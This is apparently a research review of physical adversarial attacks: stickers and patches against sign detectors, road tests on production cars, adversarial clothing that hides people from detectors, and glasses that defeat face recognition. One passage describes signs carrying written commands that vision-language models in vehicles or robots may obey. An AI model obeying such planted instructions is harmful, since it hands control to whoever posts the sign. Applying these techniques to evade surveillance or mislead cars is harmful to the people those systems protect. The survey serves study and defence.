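RP2 needs a known object, because it computes the stickers for a stop sign and they belong on a stop sign. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, removed that requirement. They designed a printed picture that someone can lay next to almost anything, after which the classifier reports the attacker's label and disregards the rest of the scene. The search maximises

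E_{x,t,l} [ log P(y* | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where p is the patch and A is the operation that pastes it into a photograph x at location l, after a rotation and change of size t. The average runs over random photographs as well as random locations and transformations. The search therefore can't exploit any particular background or object, and the finished patch has to work by itself.

Brown and colleagues think the patch exploits how classifiers are trained. Each training photograph has only one correct label, even if it shows several things, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent item. The patch presents the target's features more strongly than a real object does. In digital tests, a patch designed to make classifiers report a toaster worked far better than a picture of a real toaster pasted in the same way.

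In the researchers' physical demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the printed patch on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had computed this patch against five classifiers at once, including VGG16. In a black-box test, they computed a patch against four classifiers and tried it on the fifth, which also worked if the patch was large enough. A commercial phone app was harder to fool, and the patch had some effect only when it filled a significant part of the picture, perhaps because the researchers had not adjusted its colours for printing.

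The patch is conspicuous, but its maker can post the file online, and strangers can print and use it without knowing anything about the model or the scene. Brown and colleagues add that many systems run without a person checking each image, and that a passer-by who notices the patch may take it for art.

### Why a detector is harder to fool

Both experiments attacked classifiers, but a car has to detect a sign before it can classify it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* reports that the RP2 signs failed to fool two detectors.

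Lu's group attributed much of the difference between classifiers and detectors to cropping. When a sign is cropped closely and resized to a standard square, it fills the square whether it was 1.5 or 12 metres away, though the more distant sign is less sharp. The crop also removes much of the slant. On this view, the tests had left out most of the variation the stickers were supposed to withstand. The cutouts measured only 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker had few pixels to change, whereas each YOLO prediction drew on an area at least 64 pixels wide. A detector can also use a sign's surroundings, which a tight crop discards. Lu's group concluded only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

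Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, answered with a new version of RP2. Their target, YOLO v2, predicts 1,805 boxes for each image. The new method minimizes the highest stop-sign probability in any box, because once that falls below the detection threshold, the probabilities in all the other boxes are below it too. In early trials the patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the picture, so the researchers placed and rotated it at random while searching for a pattern. They also found that the smoothness penalty extended the attack's range.

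They filmed a full-sized poster and a pair of stickers, starting about 9 metres away. They ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used in the search. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

| Perturbation and place | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
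| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

The YOLO figures suggest that a majority vote over frames would not prevent the error, at least for this detector at close range. The results for Faster R-CNN are harder to interpret. The software reported only objects with a confidence of at least 80%, which makes a miss easier to cause, and Eykholt and colleagues give no miss rate for an unaltered sign filmed in the same way.

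*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) attacked Faster R-CNN directly. This two-stage detector first proposes regions that might contain an object, then classifies each one. Several overlapping regions can cover one sign, and the attack has to push all of them towards the wrong label, so it averages the loss over these regions as well as over simulated views. The researchers then drove towards the printed signs in a car park at 8 to 24 km/h, from about 60 metres away, with a real stop sign alongside as a control.

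The detector found the real stop sign in every frame. One altered sign was designed to make the detector label it "person". The detector recognised it as a stop sign in only one of 405 frames, labelled it a person in 190 and detected nothing in the other 214. It never recognised two other altered signs, filmed for 445 and 367 frames, as stop signs. The patterns covered much of the red area but not the white letters, so that people could still read the word. Fainter versions were much less effective. Indoors, the strong "person" pattern produced its intended label in 87% of views and the faint one in 13%.

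The drive-by tests showed that a physical pattern could fool a detector throughout a vehicle's approach. However, both teams used full knowledge of the detector, and most people would notice Chen's pattern.

A detector's use of surroundings can also help an attacker, who can put a pattern near an object instead of on it. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* compares two ways to hide a car from an overhead detector: patches on its roof and strips on the ground around it. In simulation, the strips did best, lowering the detector's confidence that an object was present by 85.51% on average. In print, the roof patch did better, cutting that confidence to between about 20% and 34% of its normal value, which the paper attributes to the patch staying consistently visible. Choosing a layout from the simulated results alone would therefore have meant choosing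 the less effective one. Adding simulated weather to the search for a pattern did not reliably improve the patch.

### Fooling a model that the attacker cannot inspect

Carmakers don't publish their sign-recognition models, so someone attacking a real car normally has to develop the attack on a substitute model and rely on it transferring to the car's. Chen and colleagues tested photographs of their three strong patterns on other detectors, with widely varying results. Six of seven other models detected the stop sign in all 15 photographs of the pattern that aimed at no particular label. The pattern designed to make the sign register as a person transferred better, and two models detected the sign in only one or two of the 15 photographs.

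A common remedy is to compute one patch against several models at once, as Brown and colleagues had done with classifiers. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, computed a patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, adjusting the weight of each during the search so that neither dominated. They then tested it on a third detector, SSD, by pasting it into a standard set of photographs. SSD's mean average precision was 32.1% with their patch, 37.5% with the best earlier patch they tried, and 52.1% with a plain white patch.

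When Zhu and colleagues used SSD instead of Faster R-CNN in the search, SSD's score fell to 21.0%, so much of the attack's strength still depended on knowing the target. The adjustable weights contributed almost nothing, since SSD scored 32.2% without them. They also printed the patch and tried it in real scenes, but they give example pictures rather than success rates.

In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to make the alteration harder to spot. They confined it to a narrow band along the edge of the sign, leaving the number or arrow untouched, and matched its colour and texture to the background. In digital tests, the altered images fooled classifiers up to 91.95% of the time, depending on the classifier. When the researchers printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away, the photographs fooled the classifier used to search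 for effective alterations 78.3% of the time and three others between 43.3% and 51.7% of the time.

Eight years after Lu's objection, this experiment still used classifiers on cropped photographs, so it reveals little about a car that must first find the sign. The evidence that people would overlook the band is also weak. Ji and colleagues used numerical measures of image similarity and left tests with people for later. On one of these measures, where 1 means identical, their edge patches scored 0.929, lower than the 0.959 for the patch method of Brown and colleagues, which is not designed to blend in.

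### Tests on production cars

Some early demonstrations on real cars used very simple materials. In 2020 the security company McAfee reported that a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign had made the cameras of two 2016 Teslas read it as 85 mph. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, a survey by Wei and colleagues, describes experiments in which markings on the road led Tesla's Autopilot to follow a false lane into oncoming traffic. Another team tested a translucent sticker for the camera itself on a Tesla Model X. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader on the road, without access to its internals. These tests were of specific systems, and manufacturers have since changed both cameras and software.

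The broadest test is by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from leading brands in the United States, and tried to stop them from detecting road signs. They used three published attacks that had already transferred between research models: the detector version of RP2 and two later methods, SIB and FTE. Because none of the original teams had released code, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from their inventors, and computed each against two substitute detectors.

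Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed-limit signs, including one that could read both. These five pairings of car and sign, tested with three attacks and two substitutes, gave 30 combinations. The researchers put the signs on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, drove past at 8 km/h, and repeated each test three times. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

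Every car displayed the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car, succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. FTE failed on all four cars, although its inventors had demonstrated it on a commercial vehicle.

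Low published transfer rates were also poor predictors of failure. RP2 had the lowest rate of the three, 18.9%, yet it was one of the two attacks that hid the stop sign from that car. The researchers informed the manufacturers and, under an agreement with them, did not name the car.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate. An attack that fails all three could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, the upper limit at 95% confidence, and one that succeeds in all three could have a rate as low as 37%. The failure of 28 combinations together is much stronger evidence that these attacks do not work on cars in general. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts all the sales of five brands, and they tested one model from each of four.

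### What happens when a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues then investigated why the attacks had failed. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute, and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars responded every time as if the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking software keeps a detection for a few seconds at most, but these cars evidently stored the sign and its location until they had passed the spot. The researchers call this spatial memorization.

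Such a memory makes signs harder to hide and false signs easier to plant. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to defeat the detector at every moment of the approach, because one good look is enough for the car to store the sign. An attacker who wants a car to register a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once. If a car gets m chances to store a sign and the attack succeeds at each with probability x, then

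chance of hiding a real sign = x^m

chance of planting a false one = 1 − (1 − x)^m

With five chances and an 80% success rate at each, the attacker hides a real sign 33% of the time but plants a false one more than 99.9% of the time. With a 50% success rate, the figures are 3% and 97%. Researchers who report only the average over frames would rate the two attacks as equally effective.

The number of chances is m = d / (v·t), where d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v is its speed, and t is the shortest time it needs to store a detection. The full calculation lets the success rate vary with distance. Wang and colleagues reprinted the three hiding attacks and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. They tested each on the detector it was designed for, at simulated speeds of 25 to 35 mph.

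| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The average is misleading for RP2, which hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, where a car would have time to store the sign. The results were very different for false signs, which SIB also includes a method for planting. Measured the same way, this method succeeded 87.6% of the time against a known detector and 64.2% against unfamiliar ones. The creation attack that Eykholt and colleagues tried as a secondary experiment may therefore deserve more attention than it got. Their stickers on a cupboard and an office wall made YOLO v2 report stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

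The estimates for hiding may be too low. The formula multiplies the chances as if they were independent, but neighbouring frames look alike, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. The estimates also average over storage times from one second down to a twentieth of a second, while the experiment showed only that one second is enough. With a shorter storage time, the formula multiplies more chances together, which lowers the result.

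Memory can't explain the whole pattern of failures on the road either, since the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Speed may have contributed, because a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 8 km/h but just over 2 at 48 km/h. With a storage time of one second and a 90% success rate at each opportunity, an attacker's chance of hiding the sign, according to the formula, is 24% at the lower speed and 79% at the higher one. The slow drive across the roof, which the researchers chose for safety, was therefore a harder test for the attacks than an ordinary street would be.

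A car that fails to detect a sign doesn't necessarily have an accident. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) argues that researchers should measure outcomes such as collision rates, with the tracking, planning and control software running. It examined three leading attacks on four detectors this way and found limitations that kept them from strongly affecting the vehicle as a whole. Designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because wind can blow a stop sign over and anyone can put a bag over it, as *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out.

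### Printed words as instructions

Some newer robots and experimental vehicles use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in words or actions. Such a model can read writing in the scene and may treat it as an instruction, so an attacker can use a sign with a plain command instead of a computed pattern of colours. CHAI, an attack published in 2025, searches for the wording and appearance of signs that will misdirect these machines. It was tested on simulated drones and self-driving cars and on a small robotic vehicle.

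The weaknesses of printed patterns matter less when the attack is a written instruction. Large lettering prints well and can be read from a distance, and separately trained models may all understand the same sentence. A vision-language model that obeys a planted sign may have read every word correctly, unlike a detector that fails to recognise a stop sign with stickers on it. Better vision would not correct the vision-language model's mistake, because the model has to work out whether the words are addressed to it and whether whoever put them there has any right to direct it.

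## Clothing patterns that hide people from detectors

People are harder to hide from detectors than stop signs, which are all flat, red and eight-sided. People differ in build, skin colour and dress, and they turn round, sit down and wear clothes that crease. An attacker can also cover the whole face of a sign, while a shirt leaves the wearer's head, hands and legs in view. Researchers have still managed to hide people from detectors, first with a square of cardboard and later with whole outfits.

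### Why every box has to fail

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that a detector usually has hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes overlapping a single object. Many of them score highly, so the software removes duplicates in a final step called non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest score, discards the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with whatever is left. This also means that if an attack defeats the best box, the next best takes its place.

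Suppose a detector finds three boxes that fit a pedestrian, with "person" scores of 0.92, 0.81 and 0.64, and its threshold is 0.5. It normally reports the first box. If an attack cuts that box's score to 0.10, the detector reports the box at 0.81 instead, so an attack has to push all three scores below 0.5 to hide the pedestrian.

Lowering the average score would therefore be the wrong goal. One pattern might bring the three scores to 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70, and another might bring all of them to 0.45. The first has the lower average, 0.30 against 0.45, but the detector still finds the person. Only the second pattern hides anyone. Attackers often minimise the highest score instead, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, do with the loss

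f(x′) = max_j { max(p_j, ν) · 1[box j overlaps the wearer] }

Here x′ is the altered video frame and p_j is the score of box j. The last factor is 1 if the box overlaps the wearer by more than a set amount and 0 otherwise, so boxes around a bystander don't count. The constant ν is a floor that stops the search from working on boxes that already score low enough. With ν at 0.5, the first pattern has a loss of 0.70 and the second has 0.5, the lowest possible value. Starting from the original three boxes, the search lowers the highest score, 0.92, until it is below the second box's 0.81, then lowers both, and so on until no score is above the threshold.

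### A square of cardboard

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, attacked YOLOv2 with a printed patch about 40 cm square, which a person holds in front of the body. To design it, they ran the detector on ordinary photographs of pedestrians and pasted the patch onto the middle of every person it found, randomly varying its size, tilt and brightness. They repeatedly adjusted the patch to lower the detector's highest score in each picture, with the usual penalties for unprintable colours and fine detail.

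YOLO scores a detected person by multiplying the box's confidence by its "person" probability. Thys and colleagues tested patches designed to lower the confidence, the "person" probability, or their product. Of the people YOLOv2 found without a patch, it still found 26.46% when the patch targeted the confidence, 39.31% when it targeted the product, and 77.58% when it targeted the "person" probability. With a patch of random noise it found 87.14%, so covering part of the body accounts for some of the effect.

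Patches optimised to lower the detector's "person" probability tended to turn into something else the detector recognised. One patch looked like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one. Such a patch would be less useful against a detector not trained on teddy bears.

These figures come from patches pasted into photographs. The researchers also filmed people holding the printed patch and found that it worked quite well if held in the right position, but they gave no success rate. They reported that it did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

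### Modelling a shirt that folds

Xu and colleagues moved the pattern from stiff cardboard to a T-shirt. Simulated rotation and scaling can't reproduce the folds of a moving shirt, so they measured some. They printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt, filmed people walking in it, and used software to find the corners of the squares in each frame. Comparing two frames shows how far each corner has moved. A formula called a thin plate spline then estimates the movement of all the points in between:

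Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σ c_i · U(‖p_i − p‖), with U(r) = r² log r

The point p has coordinates φ and ψ, and Δ is its displacement in one direction. A second formula of the same kind gives the displacement in the other direction. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole cloth evenly. The sum adds local bending, with one term for each corner p_i, and the software chooses the numbers a and c to match the measured movements. Xu and colleagues added these warps to the random changes in EOT, so the pattern had to work on average across many creased shirts.

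They then had the shirts printed and filmed two or three people walking together, one of them in the adversarial shirt. A frame in the digital test counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer and found the person in ordinary clothes. For comparison, they recomputed the patch of Thys and colleagues from its published code and put it on a shirt.

| Pattern on the shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, filmed | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, filmed |
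|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| New pattern, no cloth model | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| New pattern with cloth model | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

The cloth model raised success rates in every test but did not narrow the gap between digital and filmed results. In five of the six comparisons, the filmed rate was about three-quarters of the digital one. The digital test already placed the patterns on footage of creased, moving shirts, so the gap came from printing, new lighting and new places.

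Xu and colleagues also tested the smoothness penalty on real cloth, adding to the mixed evidence on its value. When they weakened the penalty, the success rate against YOLOv2 rose to 82% in digital tests but fell to 51% when the cloth was filmed. The extra digital success evidently depended on detail that the camera did not record.

The shirt worked well up to about 4 metres away and 20° to the side. Success dropped sharply at 30°, where the body began to hide the pattern, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not resolve the pattern clearly. The success rate was 63% for a person running on the spot and 32% for someone sitting. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), which modelled curvature and hidden areas as well as wrinkles, shows a similar effect of movement, with success of up to 100% against YOLOv2 for people standing still and 77% for people moving.

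Transferring a pattern to another detector was a bigger problem than folds. In digital tests, a shirt made for one of Xu's two detectors, YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, fooled the other only 10% to 13% of the time. The researchers then computed a pattern against both, giving extra weight to whichever was harder to fool. It succeeded 53% of the time against YOLOv2 and 47% against Faster R-CNN. The shirt was less effective against YOLOv2 than one made for that detector alone, but it worked on either, which helps only if the camera runs one of the two.

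### Sweaters and unfamiliar detectors

Wu and colleagues made transfer their main subject. Their loss works on all the boxes at once:

L = Σ max(S_i + 1, 0)²

S_i is the raw score of box i, which is positive when the detector classifies the box as containing a person. For three boxes with scores of 2, 0.5 and −3, the loss is 9 + 2.25 + 0 = 11.25. The highest-scoring box contributes most of the loss, and the third contributes nothing because its score is already well below zero.

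In digital tests, some patches worked well on detectors they weren't made for. One made for YOLOv2 cut the average precision of a version of Faster R-CNN from 78.7% to 21.1%. But a plain grey patch of the same size cut it to 45.9%, so more than half of the drop came from covering people up. A patch made for that Faster R-CNN was less effective on YOLOv3, leaving its average precision at 57.6%, compared with 65.6% for plain grey.

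The team then printed posters and sweatshirts. They photographed a person in the sweatshirts at ten locations, from the front and back and at two distances. Sweatshirts with YOLOv2 patterns hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but did not work well against other detectors. The detector FCOS missed many people holding posters but did well when the same kind of pattern was on clothing. A poster held upside down worked poorly, which suggests that the patterns exploit something specific in the detector and that a busy print alone would not be enough.

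To find out why their patterns were less effective in physical tests, Wu and colleagues put small paper patches on "paper dolls", which were printed photographs of people, and photographed the result. This excluded the effects of cloth and body movement but still involved a camera. The patches worked only slightly better on the dolls than on the posters, so the researchers attributed most of the loss to the imaging process, including pixelation and compression.

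Wu and colleagues also found that simulating folds with thin plate splines made their patterns worse, the opposite of Xu's result. They thought the warps made the search too difficult. The results may also differ because Xu's warps came from a filmed shirt, while Wu's were random. More recent work tends to model cloth realistically, as the outfits below show.

### Small prints at close range

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (April 2026), Yan, Hu and colleagues returned to the small patch and tried to make it work on more detectors. Their loss has three main parts. The first lowers the average score of boxes labelled "person" that score above a threshold. The second penalises confident boxes that fit the person closely, so that the surviving boxes land in the wrong place. The third penalises overlap between high-scoring boxes. They say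 this helps non-maximum suppression remove the boxes, which is doubtful because boxes that overlap less are more likely to survive that step. The third part may instead have helped because it also shrinks when the scores fall.

In digital tests on pedestrian photographs, each detector's output without a patch counted as 100%. Patches made for the detector being tested cut the score to 6.95% for YOLOv9 and 28.40% for Faster R-CNN. When a patch made for one detector was tested on another, the score stayed below 45% in every pairing.

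Yan and colleagues printed patches 24 cm square and tested them on people at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, facing the camera and turned 30° to either side, with 20 trials for each combination. The patches worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres and when the wearer faced the camera. Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate, since 18 successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between 68% and 99%. The short distances are a bigger limitation, because many cameras watch people from much further away than 1.5 metres, which Yan and colleagues describe as far range for surveillance. A patch would have to be 1.44 metres wide to fill as much of the picture at 9 metres as a 24 cm patch does at 1.5 metres.

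### Covering the whole body

A person can't easily carry a print that size, but can wear one. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared patches with full outfits on a simulated person, using the YOLOv5 detector. The patch from Thys and colleagues succeeded in 12.6% of images, no better than a random camouflage outfit at 12.8%. Repeating the same patch all over the clothes raised success to 62.1%.

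Their own design builds a camouflage print from small tiles, and the search adjusts both the shapes in each tile and the arrangement of the tiles. The print hid the simulated person in 97.5% of images. A version made for YOLOv8 also hid the person from YOLO26, a detector released in 2026, in 63.2% of images. The print still worked less well at a distance, with success falling from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9 metres. Random camouflage rose from 16.8% to 32.2% over the same range because the detector missed more people at that distance anyway, so the print's advantage shrank from 79 percentage points to 29. The researchers also had the outfit made, and on film it hid the wearer more than 90% of the time at most angles as they turned.

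A single clear detection may be enough to raise an alarm, even if clothing evades the detector in most frames. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, therefore optimised a shirt, trousers and hat over whole walking sequences. Their loss gives most weight to the frames in which the detector is most confident, much as a loss for a single image can target the highest-scoring box. A physics-based simulator modelled how fabrics from light to stiff hang and swing. The researchers then filmed 200 clips of people in the printed clothes and ran YOLOv3 on them. The table also includes results with one part of the method left out.

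| Outfit, as filmed | Frames in which YOLOv3 missed the wearer | Clips in which it missed the wearer throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.2% | 39.6% |
| Without the hat | 61.7% | 12.5% |
| Optimised frame by frame | 71.3% | 4.2% |
| Without cloth simulation | 56.6% | 2.1% |

Even in the best outfit, the wearer was detected at least once in about 60% of clips. The outfit optimised frame by frame avoided detection in more frames than the hatless one but in fewer whole clips, so ranking clothes by frames alone can be misleading. The misses also cluster. If each frame had an independent 86.2% chance of a miss, only about 1% of clips as short as 30 frames would contain no detection.

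The same clothes, made to fool YOLOv3, hid their wearers from YOLOv8 in 84.1% of frames and from Deformable DETR, a detector of quite different design, in 62.8%. Both rates are far higher than the 10% to 13% for Xu's shirts, though the two teams used different thresholds and definitions of success.

Whole outfits can also withstand some defences. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, filmed two people turning in circles in a printed shirt and trousers. The outfit hid them from an ordinary Faster R-CNN in about 96% of frames and from nine defended versions in at least 64.84%. Most of the defended detectors did better when the wearer was side-on, where less of the pattern shows. Success depended heavily on which detectors the outfit was designed to fool. An outfit designed only for the undefended detector worked in just 5.47%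 of frames against a version trained to resist attacks, whereas the successful outfit was designed to fool that version too.

### Thermal cameras and models that use language

Some surveillance systems combine colour images with thermal ones, which record heat. Ordinary printing changes only the colour of cloth, so a pattern that works in colour may be useless at night. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothes designed for both kinds of image. Five volunteers wore them in groups of two to four and evaded several detectors that combine the two, in various scenes. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe another heat-based design that can look harmless until the wearer activates it.

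Vision-language models such as CLIP, like detectors, can find people in footage. They score how well an image matches a written phrase, so an operator can search for "person" or something more specific. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patch that targets such models when they read infrared images. In one example, CLIP labelled the original image "person" with 96.3% probability and the altered one "zebra" with 91.8%. The attack pushes the image away from the model's usual representation of a person without imitating any particular object. The study also tested whether the patch disrupted written captions and answers to questions.

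Hiding someone from a model that writes descriptions is harder still, because the model may fill the gap with invented details. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026) proposes a method meant to avoid this, but it edits the pixels of an image file and needs full access to the model. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) applies the idea to clothing, with a logo aimed at models that combine visible and infrared images. There is still much less evidence on video search than on detectors, and results from an infrared patch or an edited file are weak evidence of how well a printed shirt would work in ordinary colour footage.

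### What remains after a missed detection

The wearer's face is usually still visible, and face recognition has its own detector, which does not need a box around the whole body. A shirt that hides its wearer from a person detector may therefore fail to prevent face recognition.

Tracking software can also bridge short gaps in detection. It predicts a person's position from their earlier movement and continues the same track if a detection reappears nearby. Hiding someone in the middle of a walk may then leave only a brief break in the record. Staying hidden from the start helps the wearer more, because the tracker can't follow a person until the detector has found them once. After a longer gap, the software may treat the returning person as someone new or mix up two people's identities. Dela Cruz and colleagues therefore argue for measuring whether a system keeps the right identity on the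 right path, as well as how many frames it misses.

The effect of a missed detection also depends on what the detector controls. If it triggers recording, a miss may mean that no footage exists. If the camera records all the time, the wearer is still on the video, and the operator can search it later with a different detector. A guard watching the screen can see the wearer without a detector. Zhou and colleagues started from photographs of real patterned garments so that their outfit would pass as ordinary clothing, but it doesn't hide the wearer from people.

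## Glasses, hats and infrared light against face recognition

An attack on face recognition has to disrupt at least one of its steps. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, count four: detection, alignment, conversion into numbers and comparison. Alignment software locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, then turns and scales the picture so that they sit in standard positions. Different attacks interfere at different points:

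| Stage | Methods that interfere with it | Effect if they work |
|---|---|---|
| The camera records the face | Infrared lights, infrared-reflecting lenses | Part of the face comes out white or black |
| Software finds the face | Makeup and hair that break up its usual contrasts | The system has nothing to compare |
| Software aligns the face | Spots of infrared light that hide landmarks | The network receives a badly aligned picture |
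| A network computes the numbers | Printed glasses, hat stickers, face paint | The numbers move away from the wearer's, or towards someone else's |

No disguise can alter the final comparison, but the comparison determines whether a disguise has done enough. Many systems use cosine similarity, which for two lists of numbers a and b is

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity s of two lists of numbers is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. For points on a sphere of radius 1, such as FaceNet's, the squared distance equals 2 − 2s, so FaceNet's squared-distance threshold of 1.1 corresponds to a similarity of 0.45.

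Suppose a system has stored the faces of Anna and Ben and accepts a match at 0.50 or above. These invented scores show what Anna could achieve with two pairs of printed glasses:

| Anna wears | Similarity to Anna | Similarity to Ben | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.82 | 0.12 | Anna |
| Dodging glasses | 0.41 | 0.18 | No match |
| Impersonation glasses | 0.30 | 0.57 | Ben |

If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.40, the dodging glasses fail. Raising it to 0.60 stops Anna from passing for Ben, but both pairs of glasses now let her dodge recognition.

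### One stored face or thousands

A phone compares its user with one stored face, and a passport gate compares a traveller with one photograph. In these one-to-one checks, attacks benefit impersonators, such as a thief with a stolen phone. Dodging the check doesn't help the phone's owner, who then has to type a passcode.

A one-to-many search compares a face with everyone in a database. If the database is a police watchlist, dodging helps the people on it, whether they are fugitives or protesters. Impersonation can send the police after someone else. Sharif and colleagues suggest that an attacker could confuse investigators by making cameras in several distant places register her at the same time. Some office door systems search a list of all staff, so an intruder may need to resemble only one of them.

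Private individuals can run such searches too. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* describes two Harvard students who linked camera glasses to PimEyes, a face search service, and retrieved strangers' names, phone numbers and home addresses. Dodging could help almost anyone whose photograph is online avoid such a search.

Longer watchlists also produce more false matches. Petrelli and colleagues cite a 2022 police test in London in which the system recognised 89% of the people sought. The estimated false-alert rate was 0.002% of passers-by with 1,000 faces on the watchlist and 0.017% with 10,000. At a station with 100,000 passers-by a day, that would mean about two false alerts a day with the shorter list and 17 with the longer.

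A disguise may therefore make someone who isn't on a watchlist more likely to be misidentified, if it moves their numbers towards those of a listed person. The mistake can also affect the person they are mistaken for. In Petrelli's experiments, the software wrongly gave one man's name to white participants 55 times when they wore no disguise and about 950 times when they wore one. There were ten conditions with a disguise and one without, so the rate per condition rose by about 70%.

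### The printed glasses

Sharif and colleagues printed patterned paper fronts for about $0.22 each and attached them to ordinary glasses frames. To impersonate a person c_t, they searched for the colour change r that minimises

Σ_x L(f(x + r), c_t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The sum runs over a set of photographs x of the wearer, so one pattern has to work across small changes of pose and expression. The change r is zero except on the frames, which covered about 6.5% of the face image. L is low when the network f assigns a high probability to c_t. The other two terms are the smoothness and printability penalties, with weights κ₁ and κ₂. For dodging, the attacker replaces L(f(x + r), c_t) with −L(f(x + r), c_x), where c_x is the wearer, so the search lowers the probability that the network assigns to the wearer.

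The celebrity network from the digital tests had not been trained to recognise anyone in the laboratory, so the researchers could not use it to test whether the glasses prevented recognition. They retrained its last layers to make two new networks. One recognised ten people, five of them celebrities, and the other recognised 143, of whom 140 were celebrities. Three of the researchers wore the glasses. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly.

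The table gives the share of photographs in which each attack succeeded. The last column counts an impersonation only if the network's confidence exceeded 0.85 for the small network or 0.90 for the large one.

| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Person impersonated | Impersonation | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Man, 41 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | Woman, 24 | 97.22% | The man of 24 | 88.00% | 75.00% |
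| 10 people | Man, 24 | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | Man, 41 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Woman, 24 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | Man, 24 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Dodging was easier than impersonation, as the researchers had expected. Some targets were much harder to imitate than others, but three wearers with two random targets each are too few to show why. Sharif and colleagues point out that one success in six attempts could still open a door that allows unlimited attempts. But their own thresholds would have stopped both of those impersonations.

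The younger man never evaded recognition by the small network with ordinary-sized frames, so his results against it come from larger frames that covered 10% of the image. He was the only person in the network's training photographs who wore glasses, and the researchers suspect that it had learned to associate glasses with him.

They also made a black-box attack on Face++, a commercial service. Randomly coloured glasses were enough to dodge it in several images. For impersonation, they refined their patterns with the confidence scores that the service returned. All four impersonations they tried succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the attacker and target. They edited the glasses into image files for these tests and did not print them.

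### Frames that resemble a real design

The 2016 patterns were blotches of bright colour. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), the same team (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues) trained a network to generate frame designs instead. A second network checked whether each design resembled real glasses, and the first was trained to pass this check while fooling the face recognition model. In an online study, participants could tell the 2016 patterns from real designs, but the team reports that the new ones were inconspicuous. Participants saw flat pictures of frames rather than glasses on someone's face.

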